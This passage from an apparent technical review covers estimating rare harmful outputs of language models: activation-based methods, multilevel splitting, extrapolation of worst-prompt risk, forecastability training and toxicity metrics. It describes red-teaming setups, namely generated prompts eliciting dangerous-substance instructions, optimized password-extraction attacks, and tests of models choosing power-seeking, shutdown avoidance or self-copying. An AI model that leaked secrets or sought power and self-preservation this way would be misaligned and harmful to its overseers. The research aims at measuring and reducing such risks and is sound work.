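In both cases, more samples would only bring the estimate closer to one in four million. Wu and Hilton found a similar limit in their models. When they used many more samples than the standard budget, Quadratic Logit Decomposition improved and then leveled off, but still performed worse than the searches. They attribute this limit to the independence assumption, because enough samples should remove the error from an uneven split.

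### The first ranking

To score an estimate p̂ against the true probability p, Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss:

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1

The loss is zero for a perfect estimate and otherwise depends only on the ratio of the estimate to the true probability. An estimate that is 10 times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one that is 10 times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so the researchers first adjusted the estimates with a fitted formula that, among other things, adds a small constant. They fitted it separately for each method and input distribution, using the true probabilities of all the target tokens except the one being scored.

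The table gives the average loss (lower is better) over the eight input distributions. It includes the best single guess for all tokens as a stand-in for naive sampling. Gaussian Logit Difference is a simple baseline that fits a normal curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
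| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Token-by-token search | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Random-walk search | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Even the best result on the four-layer model, a loss of 1.48, is imprecise. A method would get that loss if all its estimates were about four times too low or all were about 11 times too high.

The random-walk search had the lowest loss on the two larger models, and Wu and Hilton suggest that larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. On Spanish text, however, Quadratic Logit Decomposition beat the random-walk search at all three sizes. Its average advantage over a constant guess fell from 0.80 in the one-layer model to 0.46 in the four-layer model. Three sizes are too few to extrapolate from, but the decline isn't encouraging for models with dozens of layers.

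Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation-based methods because training a model to lower an activation-based estimate might prevent even failures that nobody has found. Using a search-based estimate this way amounts to finding failures and training on them, which developers already do.

### Reaching the rare event in steps

Fitting the adjustment requires the true probabilities, which are unknown in real use. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the test on the same three base models and scored the unadjusted estimates. Both searches often gave estimates of exactly zero for the rarest tokens because they had found no input that triggered them. Quadratic Logit Decomposition avoided this but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

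They also proposed an activation-based method that uses multilevel splitting, a technique that breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. The score of an activation vector is the target's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so the target wins when the score reaches zero. For a series of rising levels L₁, L₂ and so on up to zero,

p = Pr(score ≥ L₁) · Pr(score ≥ L₂, given score ≥ L₁) · … · Pr(score ≥ 0, given the level before).

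The procedure estimates these factors one at a time:

1. Start with 2,000 whitened activation vectors from real inputs.
2. Set the next level so that about 40% of the vectors reach it, and multiply the running estimate by that share.
3. Discard the other vectors and copy survivors at random until there are 2,000 again.
4. Move each vector in 900 small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it below the level. This makes the copies different from one another.
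5. Repeat until the level reaches zero.

At 40% per level, a probability of one in 10 million takes about 18 levels. Step 4 is difficult because it has to follow the distribution of the model's activations into a region where there may be no samples. Parulekar and Liu assume that each whitened coordinate follows a Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal distribution. Their method still assumes that the coordinates are independent, although one could replace this distribution with another.

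The estimate can depend heavily on how thick the tails are assumed to be. In a check on 12 target tokens with hexadecimal inputs and the two-layer model, one estimate was at least 1,000 times too low under the standard setting. With a normal distribution, 11 of the 12 were at least that much too low, and with tails heavier than the standard setting, none were. The assumed tails mattered much less for the two other input distributions in the check.

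Repeating a run doesn't reveal such errors. Repeated estimates for the same token typically differed by less than 30%, while the errors varied by one to three orders of magnitude between tokens in most settings. Some of the vectors the procedure reaches may also not correspond to any possible text. The procedure takes 300 to 400 times as long per token as Quadratic Logit Decomposition and three to seven times as long as the searches, so the methods were not compared using equal computing time.

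### A loss that stays finite at zero

To compare methods that sometimes return zero, Parulekar and Liu introduced the Shifted-Power Bregman loss. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, it is

B = ∫ (t − p) · (t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from p to p̂.

The integral adds up the distance from the true value p at every t between p and the estimate p̂, with more weight on values of t near zero. When the estimate is too low, t decreases from p to p̂ and t − p is negative, so the loss is still positive. The loss is zero only when p̂ = p.

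With α = 2 and ε = 0, this is the Itakura–Saito loss. The weight is then 1/t², which grows so fast near zero that the integral is infinite for p̂ = 0. A small positive ε caps the weight at ε^(−α), so the loss for an estimate of zero is at most p²ε^(−α)/2. Parulekar and Liu multiply each loss by p^(α−2) before averaging over tokens, so that equal relative errors produce about the same loss at every level of rarity.

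The exponent α determines how much larger the penalty is for underestimating than for overestimating. At α = 1.5, an estimate that is 10 times too low receives about the same penalty as one that is 10 times too high. At α = 2, the penalty for the low estimate is nearly five times as large as for the high one, and when the estimates are off by a factor of 1,000, it is about 170 times as large.

The loss for an estimate of zero depends on ε. At α = 1.5 and with the ε that Parulekar and Liu chose, this loss is about 30 if the true probability is one in a billion and about 3,400 if it is one in 100,000. A larger ε would reduce it, so the exact losses of the two searches don't mean much. However, the comparison between multilevel splitting and Quadratic Logit Decomposition at α = 1.5 stayed the same across four orders of magnitude of ε.

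### The ranking reverses

The average losses at the two settings of α are below. Losses are comparable within a row but not between different values of α.

| Model and setting | Random-walk search | Token-by-token search | Quadratic Logit Decomposition | Multilevel splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, α = 1.5 | 456 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
| Two layers, α = 1.5 | 453 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| Four layers, α = 1.5 | 380 | 707 | 47 | 28 |
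| One layer, α = 2 | 312,000 | 83,800 | 8 | 670 |
| Two layers, α = 2 | 285,000 | 338,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| Four layers, α = 2 | 279,000 | 538,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

When overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally, multilevel splitting is the most accurate method on two models and roughly ties for first on the third. When underestimates are penalized more, Quadratic Logit Decomposition is best on all three. The searches did best in the original test but now come last in every row, mainly because their estimates of zero were left unchanged. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the original code for Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which improved its results.

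Parulekar and Liu suggest choosing the method based on whether overestimates or underestimates do more harm. A safety auditor might reasonably prefer a method that overestimates, but Quadratic Logit Decomposition doesn't do that reliably. At α = 2, even the largest possible overestimate in this test would produce a loss of only about 20, so the method's average losses of 857 and 2,017 must come from some very large underestimates.

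Even the lowest losses at α = 1.5 are substantial. A method that was wrong by a factor of about 110 on every token would have an average loss of 17. Large errors raise the average, so the typical error is smaller, but a developer couldn't rely on a single estimate to distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in 100 million.

Multilevel splitting's advantage comes mostly from the rarest tokens, whose reference values are least certain. On the two- and four-layer models, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better for tokens with probabilities above about one in two million. When Parulekar and Liu left out tokens with fewer than 20 occurrences in the reference runs, multilevel splitting no longer led on every model at α = 1.5. But it did better at all three model sizes on tokens with 50 to 199 occurrences, where the reference values are fairly reliable.

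### Estimating without any samples

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center have since estimated rare outputs without running any inputs through the network, though only for untrained networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons with normally distributed inputs. In these simple networks, every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next.

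Their algorithm describes each layer's activations by their cumulants. The first cumulants are the means, the second are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure departures from a normal distribution. The algorithm starts with the known cumulants of the inputs and uses the network's weights to approximate the cumulants of each layer in turn. To estimate a rare event, Wu and colleagues made the last step output 1 if a value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the mean output was the event's probability.

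The tests used networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each. With about as much compute as 5,695 random samples, the algorithm estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. Naive sampling at that sample size would almost always have given an estimate of zero. The algorithm did better than every alternative tested until the probabilities were nearly 100 times smaller than one in 570,000.

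Trained networks are harder because their layers can perform related computations. In an example from the Alignment Research Center's essay, one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next layer computes it again and checks that the answers match. They always do, but a method that models one layer at a time, without tracking how each value arose, would treat the answers as independent coin flips and put the probability of a match at 0.5.

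Wu and colleagues expect estimates for trained networks to require information about how training selected the weights. They also leave open how to handle input distributions available only as a collection of examples, which is usually the case for prompts. Depth is also a problem, since their most detailed approximation did worse than sampling on networks with eight hidden layers.

### From single tokens to harmful passages

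The language models in these tests have at most four layers, and the events are single tokens that follow random strings. Nobody in these studies estimated the probability of a harmful passage from a large base model. Wu and Hilton point out that a developer worried about one token could filter it out, and that the dangerous cases probably involve long outputs or actions in the world. Parulekar and Liu say that their assumptions about activations are untested in larger models.

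Quadratic Logit Decomposition and multilevel splitting also rely on a single activation vector to determine whether the target appears. But in a harmful answer of several hundred tokens, every token affects the activations behind the next one, and the judge may need to read the whole answer. Wu and Hilton suggest turning this back into a single-token problem. For example, "writes buggy code" could be defined by whether a second model's verdict on the code ends in "YES". The rare event would then be a token from the judge, but the estimate would have to account for everything the first model might write.

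Methods for whole responses mostly use generated text rather than activations. Dorman and colleagues sample complete texts, and *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) estimates the probability of rare responses to one fixed input. In the latter paper, "base model" means any model whose event probability is being estimated, including post-trained models, so its "base model" estimates don't necessarily describe a model that has only been pretrained.

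The small transformers in the single-token tests are base models, and both studies measured them only before post-training. Neither study shows whether an activation-based estimate would still hold after post-training, or even whether it would rank the same outputs as most likely.

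## Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts in a small test set

A developer who has measured the prompt risk of 1,000 test prompts still doesn't know the worst-prompt risk among the 100,000 prompts users will send, because the riskiest of those are probably not in the test set. Jones and colleagues estimate this risk from the trend among the riskiest test prompts. If the highest risks rise steadily as prompts become rarer, one can extend the trend to prompts rarer than any in the test set. This method, called extreme-value extrapolation, can work even if no test response was harmful, as long as one can measure how probable a harmful response was.

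### A line through the highest scores

The method has five steps:

1. Measure the prompt risk p of each of m test prompts.
2. Convert each risk to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). The score rises with p and has no upper or lower limit, whereas p has to stay between 0 and 1.
3. For each of the ten highest scores, estimate the survival S, which is the share of all prompts in the distribution that score higher. For the i-th highest score, this is about i/(m + 1).
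4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, to these ten points by least squares. The slope a is negative.
5. To forecast for n prompts, set S to 1/n and solve for the score, ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a. Then convert it back to a probability, Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

Extreme value theory gives some reason to expect a straight line. For a wide range of distributions, the highest of many independent draws approximately follows one of three families of curves. For one of these, the Gumbel family, the logarithm of the survival function is nearly straight far out in the tail. But a given model's scores may not belong to the Gumbel family, and the ten highest scores out of 1,000 may not be far enough into the tail.

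Jones and colleagues chose the double logarithm by analogy with pretraining. A model's loss is the average of −ln p over the text it predicts, and the logarithm of this loss falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. They suggest that drawing more prompts and keeping the riskiest is also a kind of optimization, so −ln p for the riskiest prompt might fall in the same way. The analogy is weak evidence, so the case for the method depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

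### A worked example

Suppose that one prompt in 100 has a risk of at least 0.000001 and one in 1,000 has a risk of at least 0.001. Then −ln p is 13.8 at the first point and 6.9 at the second, so it halves when prompts become ten times as rare. Extending the line means continuing to halve it:

| One prompt in | −ln p | Risk p | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.000001 | measured |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.001 | measured |
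| 10,000 | 3.5 | 0.03 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7 | 0.18 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9 | 0.42 | forecast |

A line through ln p itself would not work, because it would predict probabilities above 1. The risk rose by a factor of 1,000 in the first step, so the line would put it at 1 for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and at 1,000 for the riskiest in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues use such a line to forecast three quantities. The first is the worst-prompt risk among n prompts, which they estimate with Q(n). In the example, this is 0.18 for 100,000 prompts.

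They also forecast the behavior frequency, which is the share of prompts whose risk exceeds a threshold τ. This frequency is 1/n, where n is the value at which Q(n) equals τ. In the example, about one prompt in two million has a risk above 0.5.

The third quantity is the aggregate risk, the probability of at least one harmful output when the model responds once to each of n prompts:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

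Jones and colleagues compute the chance of at least one harmful output by simulation, drawing the risks of common prompts from the test set and those of the rarest prompts from the extrapolated line. For fresh random prompts, this chance depends only on the average rate, but in the example the average rate also has to be extrapolated. If the line holds, the average rate is about 15 in a million, and about 95% of it comes from prompts rarer than one in 1,000, so a typical sample of 1,000 prompts would give an average several times too low. At 15 in a million, the chance of at least one harmful output from 100,000 prompts is about three in four.

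### What stood in for harm

The main experiments concerned instructions for making or handling 19 dangerous substances, ten chemical and nine biological. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 prompts meant to elicit these instructions. Jones and colleagues removed prompts that already contained a key part of the answer.

For most of these tests, they chose one sentence per substance that gave some of the dangerous information, and p was the probability that the model would respond with exactly that sentence, not the probability that a judge would call a response harmful. This takes a single pass through the model instead of many samples per prompt. But it misses every other harmful response, including other ways of giving the same information, so p can be far below the prompt risk, and the two may not rise at the same rate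 as prompts become rarer.

In other tests, p was the probability of one informative keyword, given the prompt and the earlier words of the target sentence. These probabilities are higher, but they apply to an attacker who can write the start of the model's answer.

A smaller experiment came closer to real use. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 responses per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a finished assistant, and measured the share that contained the keyword anywhere. When the keyword appeared for too few prompts, they sampled 500. This measure does not depend on the exact wording of the response, but it would also count a refusal that mentioned the keyword.

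### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest risk from any single prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested two finished assistants, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, and the base model behind each.

They compared the line with a log-normal baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores in the test set and calculates how high the highest of n scores should be. The baseline extrapolates from the mean and spread of all the prompts, while the line uses only the ten riskiest. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

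| Forecast | What p measured | Line through top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-prompt risk | Fixed sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behavior frequency | Keyword | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | Fixed sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-prompt risk | Misaligned choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behavior frequency | Misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.1 |

The line did better than the baseline in every row. This is some evidence that the riskiest prompts in a sample predict the worst unseen prompts better than the whole sample does, at least for the same model. However, the baseline is not an average rate, and much of its error might come from a bad fit to the normal curve.

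An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, but about 72% of the forecasts of worst-prompt risk were within a factor of ten of the truth. This rose to 86% when extrapolating from 900 prompts to 90,000. If the 72% and the average of 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A developer with only one test set can't tell whether its forecast is among that 28%.

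Going from 100 to 1,000 test prompts reduced the line's average error by 0.68 orders of magnitude, but the baseline's by only 0.08. The line's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. These averages combine assistants and base models, so they don't show whether the method works better before or after post-training.

The forecasts based on sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku were wrong by 0.17 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of 1.5. Assuming that the highest risk in the test set would remain the highest gave an error of 0.47 orders of magnitude. In 75% of the cases where the highest risk was below 0.5 in the test set but above 0.5 in the larger set, the forecast was also above 0.5. That figure leaves out cases where the risk stayed below 0.5, so it doesn't measure the rate of false alarms.

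These results cover an easier range than the results for fixed sentences. The larger sets had at most 10,000 prompts, and the risks had to be high enough to measure with a few hundred samples. If none of 100 sampled responses to a prompt is harmful, the prompt has a measured risk of zero and no finite score. Jones and colleagues suggest estimating such risks by importance sampling, which Angell and colleagues later did for whole responses.

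The last two rows of the table cover multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown, and copying oneself elsewhere. Jones and colleagues varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, generating about 100,000 versions for different jobs and tones. Here p was the probability that an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also a finished assistant, would choose the misaligned answer.

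The error of 0.06 is small partly because high probabilities are close together on a logarithmic scale. A forecast of 0.8 for a true value of 0.9 is off by only 0.05. When no system prompt in the test set had a risk above 0.5, the average error was 0.19 for the line and 0.28 for the baseline. When the score summarized ten questions instead of one, the two methods were about equally accurate.

Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to choose between two models for writing attacks, a cheap one that could write many prompts and an expensive one that could write fewer. Choosing by forecast gave the better option in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. Where the two options differed by more than two orders of magnitude, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

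In all these tests, the prompts in the small and large sets came from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the model, or users whose requests change after release. The large sets were also at most 1,000 times the size of the small ones, a much lower ratio than that of billions of daily queries to a typical test set.

### Forecasting without fitting a line

Angell and colleagues made a forecast for unseen prompts based on judged harm instead of a fixed sentence. They used the 7,725 rewordings of 309 harmful requests from their rewording experiment and the risks they had estimated for finished assistants. They randomly assigned 30% of the rewordings to a test set and 70% to a deployment set.

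They took F(τ), the share of prompts with a risk of at most τ, directly from the test set without extrapolating the tail. They then put it into the formula 1 − F(τ)^n and found that this reliably approximated the result on the deployment set.

The approach needs no assumption about the shape of the tail, but it can't forecast a risk higher than any in the test set. With about 2,300 test prompts and 5,400 deployment prompts, if exactly one test prompt exceeds a threshold, the forecast is a 90% chance that at least one deployment prompt will too. If that test prompt had been in the deployment set instead, the forecast would have been zero, while a forecast from a fitted line would have changed much less.

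The test was also easier than forecasting for new requests. If the random split was over individual rewordings, the test set would contain an average of seven or eight rewordings per request and cover almost all of the 309 requests. The deployment prompts would then almost all be new wordings of requests already in the test set. Angell and colleagues suggest that their risk estimates could improve the forecasts of Jones and colleagues. This would combine judged harm with a fitted tail.

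### Why the line misses

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out where the errors of the fitted line come from. An earlier version of the paper had the title *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*. They measure rarity by depth, y = −ln S, so that one prompt in e^y reaches depth y. Let q(y) be the score at depth y, M the number of test prompts and N the number of deployment prompts. The forecast minus the highest score in the deployment set is then approximately

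T + C − G,

where T is noise from the ranks of the test prompts, C comes from curvature of the tail, and G comes from kinds of prompt that are missing from the test set. The approximation works well if the tail bends slowly. For some distributions, such as those with very heavy tails, the part it leaves out can be as large as T.

**Rank noise.** Even if q(y) were straight, the forecast would vary with the prompts that happened to be in the test set. T is a random number times the slope of q at depth ln M. The number's distribution is the same for every model and depends only on how many scores are used to fit the line, the ratio N/M and the survival values assigned to the ranks.

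On average, T makes the forecast too high. With 1,000 test prompts, the method plots the highest score at a rarity of one in 1,001 and the tenth highest at one in 100. The true rarities vary from sample to sample, but their averages on a logarithmic scale are about one in 1,780 and one in 105. The plotted points therefore cover too narrow a range of rarity, and the fitted scores rise too quickly as prompts become rarer. Jones and colleagues predict ln S from the score and then solve for the score, which makes the fitted scores rise even faster.

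For a straight tail with 44 test prompts and 891 deployment prompts, the forecast is too high on average. It equals the highest score expected among about 2.7 times as many deployment prompts. This fits what Jones and colleagues found, which is that their forecasts were more often too high than too low.

The earlier version of the paper described this bias as favorable to safety. The later version warns against treating it as a safety margin, because its size depends on the settings and the shape of the tail. Assigning different survival values to the ranks can reduce the average error to zero, but the random variation remains.

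**Curvature.** A straight line forecasts too high a risk if the rise in scores slows with depth, and too low a risk if it speeds up. In the worked example, −ln p halved with each tenfold step, which gave a risk of 0.18 for one prompt in 100,000. If −ln p instead fell by only a quarter in each of the last two steps, the true risk would be 0.02, and if it fell by two thirds in each, 0.46. Either kind of bend is hard to detect from the test scores because it may begin beyond their range.

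Extrapolation can underestimate the worst-prompt risk when the test set is missing a kind of prompt that appears in deployment. Suppose one prompt in 20,000 uses an unusual trick that gives it a risk of 0.9. A test set of 1,000 prompts has a 95% chance of containing no such prompt, while a deployment set of 100,000 has a 99% chance of containing at least one. If the trick appears only in deployment, the line through the ordinary test prompts still gives a worst-prompt risk of 0.18, but the true value is at least 0.9.

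G is the amount by which the highest score among the missing kind of prompt exceeds the highest score among the other deployment prompts, or zero if it doesn't. It can therefore only make the forecast too low. A more flexible curve could reduce the error from curvature, but no method that uses only the test scores could correct for G, because those scores contain no information about the missing kind.

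### Toxic prompts from real users

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They defined a prompt's risk as the probability that the model's response would begin with a word from a list of offensive words. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven models. The models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

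One set of 2,300 prompts for Qwen3-0.6B was chosen to illustrate a large error. The line through the top 50 scores of 250 test prompts forecast a highest risk of about 0.0005 among the other 2,050 prompts. The highest risk among them was 0.032, so the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

These forecasts were too low, the opposite of the usual error in Jones and colleagues' experiments. The difference may come from the prompts. Jones and colleagues generated all the prompts for a substance from one set of instructions, whereas real users write about many subjects in many styles, so a small sample is more likely to miss a risky kind of prompt. But a tail that curves upward would also make the forecasts too low, so the direction of the error doesn't show which cause is responsible. Checking only for an offensive first word also doesn't detect dangerous instructions later in a response.

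### Training a model to have a predictable tail

If ordinary prompts reveal little about the rare ones, improving the forecasting method won't help much. Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead, by fine-tuning it until the line through a small set of prompts correctly forecasts the highest risks in a larger set. They call this forecastability training:

1. Take a large set of prompts and split it at random into a small test set and a large deployment set.
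2. Fit the line to the highest test scores and extend it to the deployment set.
3. Compute the squared difference between the line and each of the highest deployment scores. Their weighted sum is the training loss.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the loss, with a penalty for changing its behavior on the training prompts.
5. Repeat with a new random split.

Training could reduce the loss by making the model more dangerous, because when the forecast is too low, raising the risk of the test prompts brings it closer to the target. In one run with a fixed split and no protection against this, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version of the method therefore uses a score's gradient only when following it would lower that score.

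The main language-model test was a password game in which the system prompt gives the model a password and tells it never to reveal the password, and each user prompt tries to extract it. The risk is the probability that the first token of the reply is the password. About 0.3% of the prompts end in a string that an algorithm optimized to make the model leak the password, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contains none of them and a deployment set of 891 usually contains at least one. Schwarzer and Niekum started their fine-tuning from Qwen3-0.6B, which is already an assistant, although they call it "pretrained" or "base".

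On passwords held out from training, forecastability training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, so the error itself fell by a factor of nearly eight. Training the model directly to leak less reduced the squared error by a factor of less than six. So did correcting the unchanged model's forecasts with a formula fitted to the training passwords. An earlier version of the paper gave a factor of about 16 for direct training because Schwarzer and Niekum had mistakenly used different survival values for it.

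Both kinds of training lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude. Forecastability training changed the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary prompts about half as much as direct training did at the first token of a reply without reasoning, which is where the risk is measured. The difference was over 100-fold when the model reasoned first, but the first token there just opens the reasoning.

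With a stricter system prompt and new optimized attacks, the squared error fell by a factor of at least 131 at each of four model sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. To check that the model hadn't learned to leak later in its reply, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from the 4-billion-parameter model. It leaked the password in 388 of them before training and in none afterward. Direct training also eliminated the leaks, so this check supports the safety of both methods equally.

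They also trained an agent to cross a small grid and avoid traps, which appeared in few layouts. Their method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14, compared with 15 for training the agent to perform better. After they corrected both sets of forecasts with a fitted formula, the factors were 52 and 26. The method's advantage over ordinary training is therefore less consistent than the password game results suggest.

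The method was harder to apply to the real toxic prompts. In the first runs, both forecastability training and direct training ruined the models' replies. Schwarzer and Niekum then used a gentler version that lets scores that have fallen return toward their original values but penalizes any rise above them. It also limits changes in the spread of the highest scores, because squeezing them together would reduce the error without making the tail straighter. This version reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast on 33 of 40 held-out sets. The models still answered ordinary prompts normally.

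Forecastability training requires measuring risks on deployment-sized sets of prompts during training, so it saves effort only if a developer later needs many forecasts from small sets. It also helps only with the kinds of prompt in the training sets, because the loss would not straighten the tail for attacks missing from them.

Like Jones and colleagues, Schwarzer and Niekum forecast only from a small sample of prompts to a larger one for the same model. They measured tails before and after fine-tuning, but fitted a new line to the fine-tuned model and did not test whether the line fitted before fine-tuning predicted its risks. In the password game, the old line would have been useless, because 200 steps of training lowered the highest leak probability by 40 orders of magnitude. That training targeted the tail directly, so ordinary post-training might move it much less.

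## Measuring the tail of a base model

A base model continues text, so it can produce harmful text without answering a request. For example, it may complete a speaker's sentence in a news report about a racist speech, or a villain's threat in a novel. To measure p₀, the base model's prompt risk, one therefore has to specify how the prompt presents the request and which continuations count as harm.

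### What each prompt format estimates

The same request x can belong to many kinds of text s, such as an exam paper, a forum thread or a chat with an AI assistant. The prompt risk is an average over them:

p₀(x) = Σ P(s | x) · P(harm | x, s)

Suppose the prompt is only a question about making a poison. The model continues it as a harmless list of questions 70% of the time, as a forum thread 29% of the time, and as a chat with an AI assistant 1% of the time. The reply is harmful in 10% of the forum threads and 2% of the AI chats. The prompt risk is then 2.9%, almost all of it from the forum threads. With the same model, the risk becomes 2% if the tester adds words that make an AI chat certain, and 10% if the added words make a forum thread certain.

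Letting a base model continue a request, with nothing added to the prompt, estimates harmful behavior across the whole mixture of continuations. This estimate suits an autocomplete tool, but it is of little use for predicting how a future assistant will behave, because it depends heavily on how often the model replies to the request at all.

A dialogue template adds labels such as "Question:" and "Answer:" to the prompt. Sampling with this template estimates the probability of harm given that someone answers, without specifying who. An opening line that describes the speaker as an AI assistant narrows down who is answering, and the resulting probability is the closest of these estimates to the finished model's p₁. The base model may still imitate a fictional AI that misbehaves.

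Worked examples are sample exchanges placed before the real request. A tester who uses them estimates the probability of harm given a speaker who has already answered in the way shown. If one example shows the speaker refusing a harmful request, the model will probably refuse too, so the estimate reflects the example as much as the model. Examples with harmless requests bias the estimate less, because a cautious assistant and a reckless one would answer them similarly. But a long run of helpful answers might still make the model more likely to comply with a harmful request.

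A refusal rate is especially hard to interpret for a base model. A model that changes the subject has neither refused nor complied, so the compliance rate isn't 1 minus the refusal rate. It is better to count harmful outputs directly and to report separately how often the model answered.

### Expected maximum toxicity

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) introduced an early tail measure for base models. They collected 100,000 sentences from web pages linked on Reddit, with equal numbers from four ranges of toxicity, and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. For each prompt, they sampled 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens from each of five base models. The Perspective API, a classifier run by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, scored each continuation for toxicity from 0 to 1.

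The expected maximum toxicity is the highest of a prompt's 25 scores, averaged over prompts. Gehman and colleagues also reported the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation (a score of 0.5 or more). They gave both figures separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts.

| Base model | Expected maximum, toxic prompts | Expected maximum, non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts with a toxic continuation | Non-toxic prompts with a toxic continuation |
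|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 90% | 60% |
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 88% | 48% |
| GPT-3 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 87% | 50% |
| CTRL | 0.73 | 0.52 | 85% | 50% |
| CTRL-Wiki | 0.71 | 0.49 | 82% | 44% |

These figures don't determine mean toxicity. GPT-2's expected maximum on non-toxic prompts is 0.51. The mean would also be 0.51 if all 25 continuations of a prompt had the same score, but it would be only 0.02 if one continuation had a high score and the other 24 had zero. The last column is also consistent with a wide range of average rates. If every continuation of a non-toxic prompt had a 2.6% chance of being toxic, 48% of the prompts would have at least one toxic continuation. If 48% of the prompts always led to toxic text and the rest never did, the average rate would be 48%.

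Expected maximum toxicity takes the maximum over each prompt's responses and then averages over prompts, so a few extremely risky prompts barely affect it. It also misses most rare behavior. If a prompt produces a toxic continuation one time in 1,000, there is only a 2.5% chance of seeing one in 25 samples. Gehman and colleagues' sampling method also removed part of the tail, because at each step they drew only from the most likely tokens that together had 90% of the probability. Any continuation that needed a less likely token could not appear.

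The expected maximum toxicity is also not a probability of harm. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, combined several ways of reducing toxicity in a base model with 1.4 billion parameters. The share of non-toxic prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 44% to 1%, but the expected maximum fell only from 0.47 to 0.18. Nearly all of that 0.18 came from prompts with no toxic continuation.

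The five base models differ little on this measure, even though GPT-3 has over 1,000 times as many parameters as the GPT-2 model in the test. If base models generally score this close together, the measure is of little use for predicting which ones will become riskier assistants.

For 1,225 prompts, each of the five models produced at least one continuation that scored 0.9 or more. The innocent-looking prompts among them often contained an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase. A quotation mark makes the model likely to write someone else's words, so the riskiest prompts for a base model may differ from those for an assistant.

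### What was wrong with the classifier

Gehman and colleagues compared the classifier with their own judgments and found 88% agreement on 100 human-written texts, but 80% on 100 texts by GPT-2. Welbl and colleagues note that 20 tokens can be too little context to judge, and that cutting off the text can make the start of an ordinary word look like an insult.

The classifier also changed over time. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the same prompts in 2023 for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, and the number rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They also rescored existing outputs from 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark. Expected maximum toxicity changed by 0.041 on average, and the share of toxic outputs, which is an average rate, changed by 0.018. If a researcher scored a base model one year and the assistant trained from it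 the next, an apparent effect of post-training could come entirely from the change in the classifier.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, criticize the classifier for scoring text without its context. A quoted insult and a direct one therefore get the same score, which matters more for a base model than for an assistant. They also point out that Jigsaw normalized the scores on a dataset that was half toxic. On such a dataset, a score of 0.9 means the text is nine times as likely to be toxic as not. If only 1% of a model's outputs are toxic, an output with that score has, on the same evidence, about an 8% chance of being toxic.

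Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service. After that, nobody will be able to rescore old outputs or score new ones the same way. For new work, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers with public weights.

### Base models and questions about misalignment

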